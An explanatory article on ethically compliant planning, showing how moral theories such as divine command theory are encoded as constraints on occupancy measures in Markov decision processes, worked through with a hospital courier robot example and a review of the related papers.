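# Moral theories as policy constraints in Markov decision process planning

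## Planning as choosing a policy under constraints

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner works out in advance how a machine should act to complete a task. The planner usually has one measure of success, such as time or cost, and looks for the course of action that scores best on it. Ethically compliant planning keeps that measure but lets the planner choose only among courses of action that meet a condition taken from a moral theory, however well the others score. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) introduced this design and applied it to divine command theory (an act is right or wrong because a god commands or forbids it), prima facie duties (there are several basic duties, which can conflict) and virtue ethics (the standard is how a virtuous person acts). *Ethically Compliant Planning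 within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein) added act utilitarianism (do what produces the most welfare), the Golden Rule (treat others as you would wish them to treat you) and John Rawls's veil of ignorance (decide as if you did not know your own position).

In both papers, a moral principle is a test that a whole policy passes or fails, based on separate data called the ethical context. Whether this method represents a moral theory faithfully depends partly on the theory and partly on the mathematics, which was developed decades before its use in ethics and has no moral content.

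### The task as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward for each step, and a starting distribution $d(s)$ over the states. The agent always knows its current state. The transition probabilities depend only on that state and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there.

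In an example small enough to solve by hand, a hospital courier robot must get from S to a goal G, either through a ward corridor W or across a yard Y. The yard route has a higher cost, and one time in ten the robot slips off it into the corridor.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | ward | W | −1 |
| S | yard | Y with probability 0.9, W with probability 0.1 | −3 |
| S | wait | S | −1 |
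| W | go | G | −1 |
| Y | go | G | −1 |
| G | stay | G | 0 |

Every reward is zero or negative, so the best the robot can do is keep its total penalty small. The route through the ward corridor has the smaller penalty, and the model does not represent the possibility that someone could be harmed there.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a random (or stochastic) policy gives each action in a state a probability. The courier has a choice only at S, so the probabilities of ward, yard and wait describe any policy that ignores the past.

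To compare policies, we need a single number for a stream of rewards that may never end. Discounting provides one by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. For the courier, $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a penalty of 1 counts as 0.9 on the next step and about 0.35 ten steps from now. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects from state $s$ onwards.

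From W or Y the robot pays 1 and then nothing more, so both states have value −1. The values from S follow:

- always ward: −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9
- always yard: −3 + 0.9 × (−1) = −3.9, since W and Y are worth the same
- wait for ever: −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10

Taking the ward corridor is the best plan. The standard test of that is the Bellman optimality equation, which requires the value of each state to equal the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value:

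$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. At S, the three candidate values are −1.9 for ward, −3.9 for yard, and −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71 for waiting one step and then behaving optimally. The largest is −1.9, which matches the optimal value at S used in the waiting calculation.

### Counting what the policy does

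A policy's value measures how well it performs but gives very little information about what the agent does along the way. The occupancy measure describes this behavior. For a state $s$ and action $a$, $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes $a$ in $s$. A visit at the start counts as 1, a visit one step later as 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. Only one action is available at W, Y and G, so the occupancy of each of these states equals that of its action.

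| Policy | S | W | Y | G | Total | Value from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always ward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 10 | −1.9 |
| always yard | 1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 10 | −3.9 |
| wait for ever | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The total is 10 for every policy, including random ones. At each step the robot is in exactly one state and takes exactly one action, so step $t$ adds $0.9^t$ to the count whatever the robot does, and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … comes to 10. A policy can only move this fixed stock of attention from one place to another. (Cevher (2025), in *Linear Programming*, a set of lecture slides, multiplies every occupancy by $1-\gamma$ so that the total is 1 and the numbers form a probability distribution. Anyone who sets a numerical limit on an occupancy needs to know which scale is in force.)

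Finding the best policy now becomes a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to conditions that are themselves weighted sums:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \sum_{s}\sum_{a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a'}\mu(s',a')=d(s')+\gamma\sum_{s}\sum_{a}T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'$$

$$\mu(s,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } s,a$$

The top line multiplies each action's reward by how often the robot takes that action, then adds up the products. The total equals the policy's value from the starting distribution.

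The middle line is a book-keeping rule with one equation per state. The left side is the total discounted activity in state $s'$, and the right side adds up the two ways of getting there, starting in $s'$ or arriving from somewhere else one step later. For the ward corridor, the equation is $\mu(W,go)=0.9\,\mu(S,ward)+0.09\,\mu(S,yard)$, where 0.09 is the discount times the one-in-ten chance of a slip. Without these equations, the solver could assign the robot a long stay in a desirable state it could not reach. Adding the equations gives total = 1 + 0.9 × total, which confirms that the total is 10.

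The last line forbids negative visits.

Both ethics papers write the top line slightly differently. They use a reward $R(s,a,s')$ and sum it over next states without weighting by the transition probabilities. Taken literally, this would give the yard route a penalty of 6 instead of 3, because the route has two possible outcomes. Using the expected reward $r(s,a)$ avoids this error.

This is the dual program. The primal has one variable per state and finds the smallest values $V(s)$ that are at least as large as what each action offers. Both programs have the same optimum. The names vary by convention. Cevher and the ethics papers call the occupancy version the dual, while Van Roy (2025), in lecture notes also titled *Linear Programming*, calls it the primal. The occupancy version is useful for ethical planning because its variables describe conduct, so a rule about conduct can be added directly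 as another constraint. The value version has no variable for how often the robot enters the ward corridor, though Nashed and colleagues find that version more natural for some of their own constraints.

A solver returns occupancies, and the robot needs a policy. To recover one, divide each action's occupancy by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')}$$

If a state has no occupancy, the ratio is undefined, and any action can be assigned to that state because the robot never reaches it. Little is lost by considering only such memoryless policies. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof that a policy that depends on the agent's whole history has the same occupancies as some memoryless policy, and therefore the same value.

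### What one more line can do

An MDP with extra conditions of this sort is a constrained MDP. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write it as the program above with further rows, each requiring some weighted sum of occupancies to reach a threshold. (An upper limit is the same thing with the signs reversed.)

Suppose the hospital wants less robot traffic past the patients and limits the occupancy of W to 0.63. Always taking the ward corridor gives an occupancy of 0.9, which breaks the limit. Always taking the yard gives 0.09, well within the limit, and has a value of −3.9. This is the best deterministic policy that meets the limit, since waiting forever has a lower value.

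A randomized policy does better. If the robot chooses ward with probability $p$ and yard otherwise, the occupancy of W is 0.09 + 0.81$p$ and the value is −3.9 + 2$p$. The limit allows $p$ up to two thirds, where the value is about −2.57. Mixing in some waiting would also keep the robot out of the corridor, but it would lower the value more than choosing the yard does.

The occupancies that satisfy the original program form a flat-sided shape whose corners are deterministic policies, and a weighted sum of occupancies always reaches its maximum at a corner. For the courier, the shape is a triangle with ward, yard and wait at its corners. The new constraint cuts off the ward corner and creates another partway along the edge from ward to yard. The best permitted policy is at this new corner, so it randomizes between ward and yard. Banning an action outright sets its occupancy to zero, which keeps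 only one face of the shape. The corners of that face were already corners of the original shape, so a ban by itself never requires randomization.

Limited randomness is enough for an optimal policy. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that if some policy meets all $M$ constraints, there is an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. The courier's policy has one constraint and uses one extra action.

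Randomness means that the last step, converting occupancies back into a policy, needs more care. Svegliato and colleagues mention two methods: using the ratio above, or picking the action with the largest occupancy in each state. Nashed and colleagues give only the second. Only the ratio guarantees that the policy stays within the limits that the occupancies satisfy. Picking the largest is harmless in an ordinary MDP, but not in the capped courier problem. Ward has two thirds of the occupancy at S, so the robot would choose ward every time. Its occupancy of W would go back up to 0.9, which breaks the limit even though the program's solution satisfied it.

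No penalty per visit to W can replace the extra constraint. Below about 2.47 per visit, the robot's best plan is to always choose ward. Above that, it is to always choose yard, until the penalty reaches about 68 and waiting for ever at S becomes better. At the penalty where ward and yard tie, both are worth about −4.12, and so is every mixture of them, including mixtures that violate the constraint. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that an unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimum, so maximising a single combined reward cannot be relied on to pick out a random policy.

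Two features of the capped solution matter when the limit represents a moral constraint. First, the limit holds only on average. In any one run, the robot either passes through the ward corridor, for a discounted count of 0.9, or does not, for a count of 0, so no run has a count of 0.63. Second, the limit makes the best policy for some runs depend on other, unrelated runs. Suppose half the runs begin at Y instead of S and never enter the corridor. A robot that always takes ward from S now averages 0.45, so the best permitted policy at S becomes ward every time, even though nothing at S has changed. Tercan and Ozay identify this dependence on the starting distribution as a central difficulty of constrained MDPs, since in an ordinary MDP one policy is best wherever the agent starts.

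Engineers may not want a random policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* observes that randomisation is hard to defend where people expect an explanation of what a system did, such as in autonomous driving. If a family asks why the robot came past the bed today, telling them that it does so seven times in ten will not help much. But the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best random one, and finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every large case. If we allow random policies and use a single discount factor throughout, the same question is an ordinary linear program.

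A moral theory offers a standard of right action and an explanation of why right actions are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports general agreement that a mapping from facts to correct verdicts is not a moral principle if it has no explanatory force. A constraint that claims to encode a moral theory must therefore be judged both by the policies it permits and by how much of the theory's reasoning it preserves.

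## Keeping the task and the ethics in separate models

Engineers usually try to improve a planner's behavior by changing its reward. If a self-driving car speeds past schools, an engineer adds a penalty for speeding near schools, then raises it if the car still speeds. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) call this reward modification in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, and judge it the most popular but least effective way to alter a planner's behavior. Ethically compliant planning uses the reward to describe the task and represents the ethics in a separate model.

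### Ethics inside the reward

Svegliato and colleagues object to reward editing partly because small changes to a reward can produce large and unpredictable changes in behavior. For the courier robot, raising the penalty per corridor visit from 2.46 to 2.48 crosses the switching point and cuts the corridor's occupancy from 0.9 to 0.09. An engineer can work out that point by hand in a model this small, but in a large one can find it only by solving the problem again and looking at the result because, as Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett point out, there is no general theory for determining which reward will produce a given behavior.

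Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, met the same difficulty outside ethics. They studied how one party can steer another party's planner by adding rewards, for example when a network defender plants fake machines to mislead an attacker. A small error about the attacker's own reward can ruin the defender's plan, because the attacker's best response changes abruptly.

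Numerical limits are gentler. If the hospital raises its limit on corridor occupancy from 0.63 to 0.64, the robot's probability of choosing the ward route goes from 0.667 to 0.679. (This smoothness doesn't extend to prohibitions. Adding one forbidden state can change the whole route.)

The other complaint is that a reward combines things that have no common measure. In the courier problem, each step spent waiting reduces the reward by one. A penalty of 2.5 per visit therefore implies that driving past the patients is exactly as bad as two and a half steps of delay. Probably nobody at the hospital believes this, and the engineer may have picked 2.5 only because it produced the right route. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett add that a large enough future reward can outweigh any finite penalty, whatever the penalty represents.

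This second complaint is weaker than it looks when the alternative is a numerical limit, because a limit also implies an exchange rate. At a limit of 0.63, each additional visit the hospital allowed would improve the robot's score by about 2.47, which is the same rate at which the penalised robot switches routes. The advantage of a limit is that the hospital chooses the number of visits and the exchange rate follows from it, instead of the other way round. Hospital staff can discuss how often robots should pass the beds much more easily than what a pass is worth in minutes.

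### Governors and weighted norms

Other designs also keep ethics out of the task reward. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* attributes one of them, the ethical governor, to the roboticist Ronald Arkin. A governor checks the actions a robot is about to take and blocks any that violate an ethical constraint. The rest of the robot's software can stay unchanged.

Svegliato and colleagues object that a governor is myopic because it considers only the immediate action. Suppose the hospital bans robots from the ward corridor, and a loading bay's only exit opens onto that corridor. A governor that checks one move at a time will let the robot enter the bay and then block it from leaving. A planner that optimises the whole route under the same ban keeps the robot out of the bay, because entering it gains nothing.

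The objection doesn't apply to every governor. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes Arkin's version as evaluating a plan before the robot executes it, and a check on the full plan would catch the loading bay. But a governor can only reject plans, so another component has to find the best plan that would pass. A constrained program does the checking and the searching together. Checks during operation are still useful, because a policy computed in advance is only as good as the model behind it. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), for example, uses explicit social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules to steer a running system.

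Svegliato and colleagues knew of only one earlier method that both followed explicit ethical rules and planned ahead. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, wrote a cleaning robot's norms in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "at all future times, no human is injured", and gave each norm a weight:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
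| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

The robot may suspend a norm for one time step at a cost equal to the norm's weight, and the planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected discounted cost. In one simulation, there is broken glass on the floor, and a person has a 0.125 chance of walking into the room at each step. Leaving the glass for one step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, while vacuuming it up damages the robot and costs 200, so the robot vacuums. In another simulation, the robot can warn the person instead, even if that means interrupting a phone call. Warning the person and then leaving the glass costs about 104, so the robot does that.

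Svegliato and colleagues argue that this design cannot represent moral theories that aren't expressed as norms, and that it cannot guarantee ethical behavior because real-valued weights define both the task and the ethics. The second criticism holds for the cleaning robot. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Kasenberg and Scheutz use, giving up cleaning forever carries a total penalty of 100, so the robot would accept an immediate one-in-400 risk of injuring someone rather than stop cleaning for good.

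However, this trade-off arises only because cleaning is on the list of norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that their algorithm mainly computes which actions are allowed in each state, so a separate reward-maximiser can choose among those actions, with the norms taking priority. If cleaning became that separate reward, no amount of it would justify a risk of injury. The important difference is then that one design minimises violations and the other limits them. Minimising gives an answer even when the norms conflict, but the task is only used to break ties. With a limit, the planner can accept violations up to that limit to do the task better, but there may be no policy that meets it.

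A later paper, *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), also keeps the ethical constraint separate from the task reward. The agent maximises a single reward subject to a formula in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

### Task model, ethical context and moral principle

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, published the first version of their design in 2020. An ethically compliant planner has three parts, written $\langle D, E, \rho\rangle$:

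- $D$ is the decision-making model, such as an MDP. It describes the task and contains no moral judgments.
- $E$ is the ethical context, the data that the moral test needs. This might be a list of forbidden states, a table of penalties for neglected duties, or recordings of how a moral exemplar behaved.
- $\rho$ is the moral principle, a function that takes a whole policy and labels it moral or immoral in light of $E$.

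The planner then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ V^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho(\pi)$$

Two hospitals could share the principle "never move into a forbidden state" but supply different lists of states. They could also keep their lists when they replace the robot's reward. The sample code on the npm page for *morality*, the open-source library that accompanies this work, separates the task from the ethics in the same way. One line builds an agent from a small grid map, the next builds a divine command theory object from a list of three cells, and a third passes both to a solver. To switch to another theory, a user rewrites the second line.

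In the 2020 paper, an engineer chooses the task model and an ethicist chooses the ethical context. The 2021 paper gives both jobs to "a developer". Even if two people divide the work, they can't work independently, because the ethical context can only refer to states that the task model contains. If the hospital wants the robot to avoid the corridor while patients are asleep, someone has to add whether patients are asleep to the model, even though it makes no difference to the delivery. The driving model in the 2021 paper includes a similar variable. The car observes whether pedestrian traffic is light or heavy, but this has no effect on travel time, which is all the reward measures. Each added detail multiplies the number of states, but without the extra detail, as Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett recognise, a policy can't distinguish situations that are equivalent for the task but very different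 morally.

A planner is realizable if at least one policy satisfies its moral principle. If none does, Svegliato and colleagues advise developers to reconsider the system's moral implications, and perhaps to extend the task model or adjust the ethical context if that is safe. (Whether a planner should simply fail in such cases is disputed.) They also suggest that when stakeholders disagree, developers could require a policy to satisfy every stakeholder's principle. This can only shrink the set of permitted policies, so greater disagreement makes it more likely that no policy remains.

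When a moral policy does exist, the price of morality measures what it costs the task:

$$\psi=\max_{s}\left|V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s)-V^{\pi^*}(s)\right|$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy without the moral principle and $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy that satisfies it. For the courier with a corridor limit of 0.63, the value from S falls from −1.9 to about −2.57 and the values of the other states don't change, so the price is about 0.67.

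In the 2020 paper, Svegliato and colleagues computed the price for a simulated robot crossing a library. The robot moves one square at a time, with a small chance of slipping sideways, and has two duties, Quiet Operation and Personal Space. It takes a longer path than the unconstrained robot to avoid being too loud or too close to people, at a price of 12.7, or 15.2%. This figure measures only the loss to the task, not how much disturbance the detour prevented, so it isn't enough to judge whether the detour was worth making.

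### What Theorem 1 proves

A moral principle tests policies, but the linear program works with occupancies. To connect them, Svegliato and colleagues offer Theorem 1: any moral principle $\rho$ can be expressed as a moral constraint $c_\rho(\mu)$ on the occupancy measures. Their proof is a short sketch. If $\pi_\mu$ is the policy recovered from the occupancies $\mu$ by the usual ratio, the constraint is simply the principle applied to that policy:

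$$c_\rho(\mu)=\rho(\pi_\mu)$$

This is a change of notation, and it works for any test. A principle that is satisfied only if the courier's probability of choosing the yard is a rational number would also become a "moral constraint", though a useless one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the constraint will be linear or that a computer can solve the resulting problem. Svegliato and colleagues treat linearity as a separate property. The principles they give for their three theories are linear, but they acknowledge that utilitarianism and Kantianism may need nonlinear ones.

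Some quite reasonable principles are hard to handle. Suppose the hospital decides that the robot must not leave its choice of route to chance. Part of this requirement is

$$\mu(S,ward)\times\mu(S,yard)=0$$

Always taking the ward satisfies the principle, and so does always taking the yard, but a half-and-half mixture of the two does not. No set of linear constraints can express it, because the average of two solutions to linear constraints is always another solution. If the hospital also keeps its limit on corridor visits, the planner has to find the best deterministic policy that meets a limit, which is NP-hard in general. Theorem 1 covers both this principle and the easy ones.

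The theorem also applies only to policies that ignore the past. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) stress in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that a policy with memory and its memoryless counterpart can produce quite different runs, even though their occupancies match.

For example, suppose the courier always waits exactly one step at S, so that staff can clear the way, and then takes the ward corridor. Its occupancies at S are 1 for waiting and 0.9 for taking the ward corridor. The memoryless policy with the same occupancies waits with probability 1/1.9, or about 0.53, at every step at S. It sets off with no warning in 47% of runs and waits four steps or more in about 8%. Only the first policy satisfies a rule that requires one step's warning every time. Because the two policies have identical occupancies, no constraint on those occupancies can express the rule.

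The standard remedy is to put the relevant history into the state, for example by splitting S into "just arrived" and "has waited". Kasenberg and Scheutz similarly attach a record of each norm's progress to every state. Their method's time and memory requirements grow exponentially with the number of norms.

### Rooms the robot never enters

Even for memoryless policies and simple principles, the constraint isn't equivalent to the principle, because the occupancies don't determine what the policy does in states the robot never visits. Wu and colleagues prove that a policy has a given set of occupancies if and only if it matches the occupancy ratio in every visited state. Many policies can therefore share the same occupancies, and a moral principle may approve of some and reject others.

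This matters because some of the principles in the 2021 paper refer to every state. The principle for divine command theory, for instance, requires that in every state the chosen action has zero probability of leading to a forbidden state $f$. The corresponding constraint multiplies that probability by the occupancy:

$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a)=0$$

If the robot never takes action $a$ in state $s$, the occupancy is zero and the constraint holds automatically, wherever the action would lead.

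We can see the difference by adding the loading bay to the courier's MDP as a new state B and making W a forbidden state. The only action in B, leave, leads to W. The robot never starts in B, and no action leads there.

- Under the principle, every policy must choose leave in B, because there is no alternative, and leave goes to W with probability 1. So every policy is immoral and the planner is unrealizable.
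- Under the constraint, the book-keeping equation for B already makes $\mu(B,leave)$ equal to 0, so the bay has no effect. The constraint excludes the ward route, and also the yard route because of its one-in-ten chance of a slip into W. The robot can still wait at S forever. This has a value of −10, and the program reports it as the optimal solution.

The planner therefore returns a policy that is immoral by the planner's own definition. Every policy that satisfies the principle also satisfies the constraint, but a policy can satisfy the constraint and still violate the principle.

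The robot could end up in the bay even though the model contains no way in. A porter might push it there, or the map might be wrong. Condemning the robot for what it would do there is therefore less absurd than it seems. If the bay had a second, harmless exit, we would want the policy to use it, but the constraint provides no reason to, because the solver's occupancies leave the choice of exit open. Theories that evaluate an agent's dispositions, such as virtue ethics, give a further reason to consider what the robot would do in situations that never arise.

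Developers can close this gap in two ways. They can rewrite the principle to cover only states the policy can reach, which makes it agree with the constraint in this example. Or they can give every state a small probability of being the starting state. Every state then has some occupancy, the ratio always defines a policy, and the program with the loading bay correctly has no solution. But this also changes the averages on which any numerical limit depends.

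The price of morality has a related problem because it is the largest loss over all states, including unvisited ones. Suppose the courier with a corridor limit of 0.63 has a storeroom it never enters, where it could either go straight to G or wait. The price of morality is still 0.67 if the software fills in "go" for the storeroom, but 9 if it fills in "wait", even though the robot behaves identically in both cases.

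### The user study

To test whether the design helps developers, Svegliato and colleagues recruited seven planning and robotics experts who had experience with MDPs but not with ethics. The experts received a model of a car that drives through a small city to an office, and had to make the car follow a rule. The rule allowed it to drive at high speed in light pedestrian traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once in expectation, and never at high speed in heavy traffic. In random order, each expert implemented the rule once by editing the reward and once by filling in the duties, penalties and tolerance of the prima facie duties framework.

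With the duties framework, every expert produced a policy that was optimal for the task and had exactly one violation. With reward editing, most policies failed. Some had more than one violation and reached the office sooner, while others had less than one and were slower than necessary. Development took a mean of 24 minutes with the duties framework and 45 minutes with reward editing.

The difference in accuracy is convincing, but the choice of rule explains much of it. "At most once in expectation" limits an expected count, and the duties framework can set that limit directly by giving each of the two lapses a penalty of 1 and setting the tolerance to 1. A reward function has no such setting. As the courier example showed, a penalty per visit generally leads to a deterministic policy, which will meet the limit exactly only by luck. Even an engineer who made no mistakes but could only adjust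 penalties would often end up above or below the limit, which is the pattern Svegliato and colleagues found.

A different rule might have produced a different result. If the experts had only needed to stop the car from driving at high speed in heavy traffic, one large penalty in the reward would have been enough. For this part of the rule, the duties framework also requires a penalty so large that using any of the tolerance on such driving is never worthwhile.

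The difference in development time is harder to interpret. With seven people, one or two slow participants could account for much of the 21-minute gap. Each expert also knew the driving model better by the second task, and seven people can't be split evenly between the two task orders.

The experts didn't have to make any moral decisions, because the instructions already specified which kinds of driving counted as lapses and how many to allow. They were translating one numerical rule into another. A developer starting from a moral theory would have to choose those numbers first. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett think that finding the right constraints is about as hard as choosing a definition of fairness, and that the best choice often depends on where the system will operate.

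## Divine command theory as a set of forbidden states

Of the three theories that Svegliato and colleagues encode, divine command theory has the simplest ethical context, a list of states that the agent must never enter.

### The theory as its defenders hold it

The philosopher Philip Quinn states the theory as two principles in *Divine Command Theories of Ethics* (2005). An action is obligatory if and only if, and just because, God commands it, and it is wrong if and only if, and just because, God prohibits it. "If and only if" means that duties match commands exactly, and "just because" adds that the command makes the action a duty.

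Defenders of divine command theory differ over how God's commands relate to obligation. Edward Wierenga holds that God causes an action to be obligatory by commanding it, while Robert Adams holds that being obligatory consists in being commanded by God. Adams limits the theory to obligation and wrongness. He holds that goodness consists in resembling God and doesn't depend on any command.

This limit helps with an objection that goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. If God commands truth-telling because it is already obligatory, the obligation doesn't come from the command. If truth-telling is obligatory only because God commands it, then, as Ralph Cudworth objected, lying would be obligatory if God commanded that instead. Quinn replies that a defender can accept Cudworth's point and still deny that God could command lying, because God's nature is good and doesn't change.

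Adams thinks an obligation also requires God to give a command. *Theological Voluntarism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) reports his view that obligation is social and arises only when one party makes a demand on another. If God wants something but doesn't command it, doing it is good but not required. Other defenders think God's intention is enough. They point out that someone who ignores a full dishwasher can't excuse it by telling their spouse "you didn't tell me to". Adams's version suits an engineer better, because an engineer can write down a command but would have to guess at an unspoken intention.

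### From forbidden states to a linear constraint

The ethical context contains a single item, a set $F$ of forbidden states. Svegliato and colleagues classify divine command theory as absolutist, so their moral principle has no exceptions:

$$\rho_F(\pi)=\bigwedge_{s\in S,\,f\in F}\big(T(s,\pi(s),f)=0\big)$$

The large wedge means "and", so the equation must hold in every state.

To turn this into a constraint on occupancies, consider a policy that may choose at random. It breaks the principle if, in some state, it gives a positive probability to an action that could lead to a forbidden state. So for every state, action and forbidden state, either $\pi(a\mid s)$ or $T(s,a,f)$ must be zero, which means that their product must be zero. In a state the robot visits, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is zero exactly when $\mu(s,a)$ is zero, so we can replace one with the other, which gives the constraint used in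 the loading-bay example:

$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a)=0\quad\text{for every } s,a,f$$

The transition probability is a fixed number in the model, so each equation is linear. (The replacement isn't valid in states the robot never visits, hence the gap described earlier.)

None of these products can be negative, so we can add them up for each forbidden state without losing anything:

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{a}T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a)=0$$

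The same sum appears in the book-keeping equation for $f$, where it counts arrivals from other steps. The constraint therefore lets the robot start in a forbidden state but never enter one.

A limit of zero has two advantages over the corridor limit of 0.63. It holds in every run, not just on average, because a count that is never negative can only average zero if it is always zero. The planner can also enforce it by deleting actions before it starts planning. It removes every action with any chance of reaching $F$, then every action that might lead to a state with no actions left, and repeats until nothing changes. This leaves an ordinary MDP, so the best policy doesn't depend on where the runs begin.

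### The courier and the car

Without the loading bay, forbidding W still leaves the courier waiting at S for ever. Two of its actions could lead to W, so the constraint requires

$$1\times\mu(S,ward)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times\mu(S,yard)=0$$

The size of the 0.1 slip chance makes no difference, because dividing by it leaves $\mu(S,yard)=0$, and a chance of one in a million would also exclude the yard. The value from S falls from −1.9 to −10 and no other state loses value, so the price of morality is 8.1. The delivery never arrives, although the planner counts as realizable and has found the best moral policy.

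Svegliato and colleagues got much milder results with their simulated car. On three navigation tasks, forbidding high speed led to a loss of between 14.55% and 20.12% of the unconstrained value. Forbidding normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic as well raised the loss to between 21.13% and 27.92%. The car still took the shortest route, at low or normal speed.

The car does better because it never enters a forbidden state by accident. Chance determines the traffic, but the car sees the traffic before it chooses a speed, and a slower speed is always available. The model has no state for hitting someone. If every road led to such a state with some tiny probability, and a developer put that state in $F$, the car would stay at home and incur a 120-second penalty at each step. The simulations show that forbidden states work well when the agent fully controls whether it enters them, but they don't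 test the courier's problem.

### Small risks

It isn't obvious whether an absolute prohibition should cover a 10% chance of slipping into a forbidden state. Strictness is reasonable for some states. A hospital might want its robot to avoid any action with a known chance of giving a patient someone else's medicine, even if the alternatives take much longer. But almost any physical movement has some chance of hurting somebody, and so does standing still if the robot is blocking a fire exit. If the model included enough of these risks, the prohibition would rule out every policy.

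Under the strict rule, the verdict also depends on how well the engineers have measured the robot, even if the robot and the yard stay the same. If they watch ten yard crossings, there is about a 35% chance that they see no slips. They might then enter a slip probability of zero, and the planner would permit the yard. After a hundred crossings, they would almost certainly have seen a slip, and the planner would forbid the yard.

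Quinn's principles make wrongness depend on what God has prohibited, so they don't settle whether it is wrong to risk entering a forbidden state. "Do not enter the corridor" and "do not risk entering the corridor" are different prohibitions. The encoding always uses the second and treats any nonzero probability of entering as a violation.

A probability threshold would relax it, but the effect depends on what the threshold applies to.

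The hospital could apply a risk limit to each action. If the limit is a 10% chance of entering W, the robot takes the yard and the price falls to 2. Over ten deliveries, however, the chance of at least one slip is about 65%. The verdict also depends on how the model divides up time. A 5% limit forbids crossing the yard as one action, but allows it if the model splits the crossing into ten moves, each with a slip chance of about 1%.

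**Discounted visits.** Limiting the occupancy of W accounts for accumulation and keeps the program linear. Always taking the yard gives W an occupancy of 0.09, so the hospital might set a limit of 0.045 to try to halve the risk. The best memoryless policy would then wait ten steps on average before crossing the yard, which reduces the value to −6.95 but leaves the chance of a slip at one in ten. The occupancy is lower only because discounting makes later slips count for less.

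The hospital could limit the probability that the robot ever enters W during the whole run, with no discounting. This is probably closest to what the hospital wants. But a memoryless robot that has any chance of leaving S will eventually leave, and its chance of entering W is then at least 10%. Under a 5% limit, it must wait forever. A robot that could toss a coin once and remember the result could do better by crossing in half the runs and waiting forever in the rest.

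Each of these thresholds needs a number. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas concede that such numbers can look arbitrary, but say that engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a broader argument about what is acceptable in use. A hospital may accept a 5% threshold justified this way, but a divine command theorist would accept it only if the command itself allows for acceptable risk.

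### Acts, omissions and positive commands

Quinn's principles are about actions, while $F$ is a set of states. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, stay closer to the theory. They encode the Ten Commandments in a machine-readable file, where each entry lists a kind of act, whether it is good or bad, and who it concerns.

Their first test case is a runaway train that will kill five people unless an automatic controller diverts it towards one worker. Diverting the train would be a direct killing, which the commandments forbid, so the controller must let the train continue. (Rautenbach and Keet acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether failing to prevent a death also counts as killing.) If $F$ contains "someone has died", no policy passes, because both choices lead to a death. To make the planner let the train continue,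 the developer would have to create a separate state for a death caused by diverting the train and forbid only that one.

A more direct approach is to forbid actions in particular states by setting $\mu(s,a)=0$ for each forbidden pair, which keeps the program linear. If the hospital forbids the robot from choosing ward at S, the robot takes the yard, at a cost of 2, and a slip into the corridor counts as an accident rather than disobedience.

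The disadvantage of forbidding acts is that developers have to list them all themselves. If they mark W as a forbidden state instead, the transition probabilities show every action that could lead there. When developers leave an action off the list, the robot could take it even if it was sure to end in the corridor.

Positive commands are harder to encode. They matter to the theory, since Quinn's case for it within Christianity relies on the commands to love God and one's neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also counts helping one another, when it wouldn't be inconvenient, among everyday obligations. Rautenbach and Keet include one positive commandment, respect for parents. They omit the commandment against coveting because it prohibits a desire rather than an action, and a command to love seems to raise the same problem.

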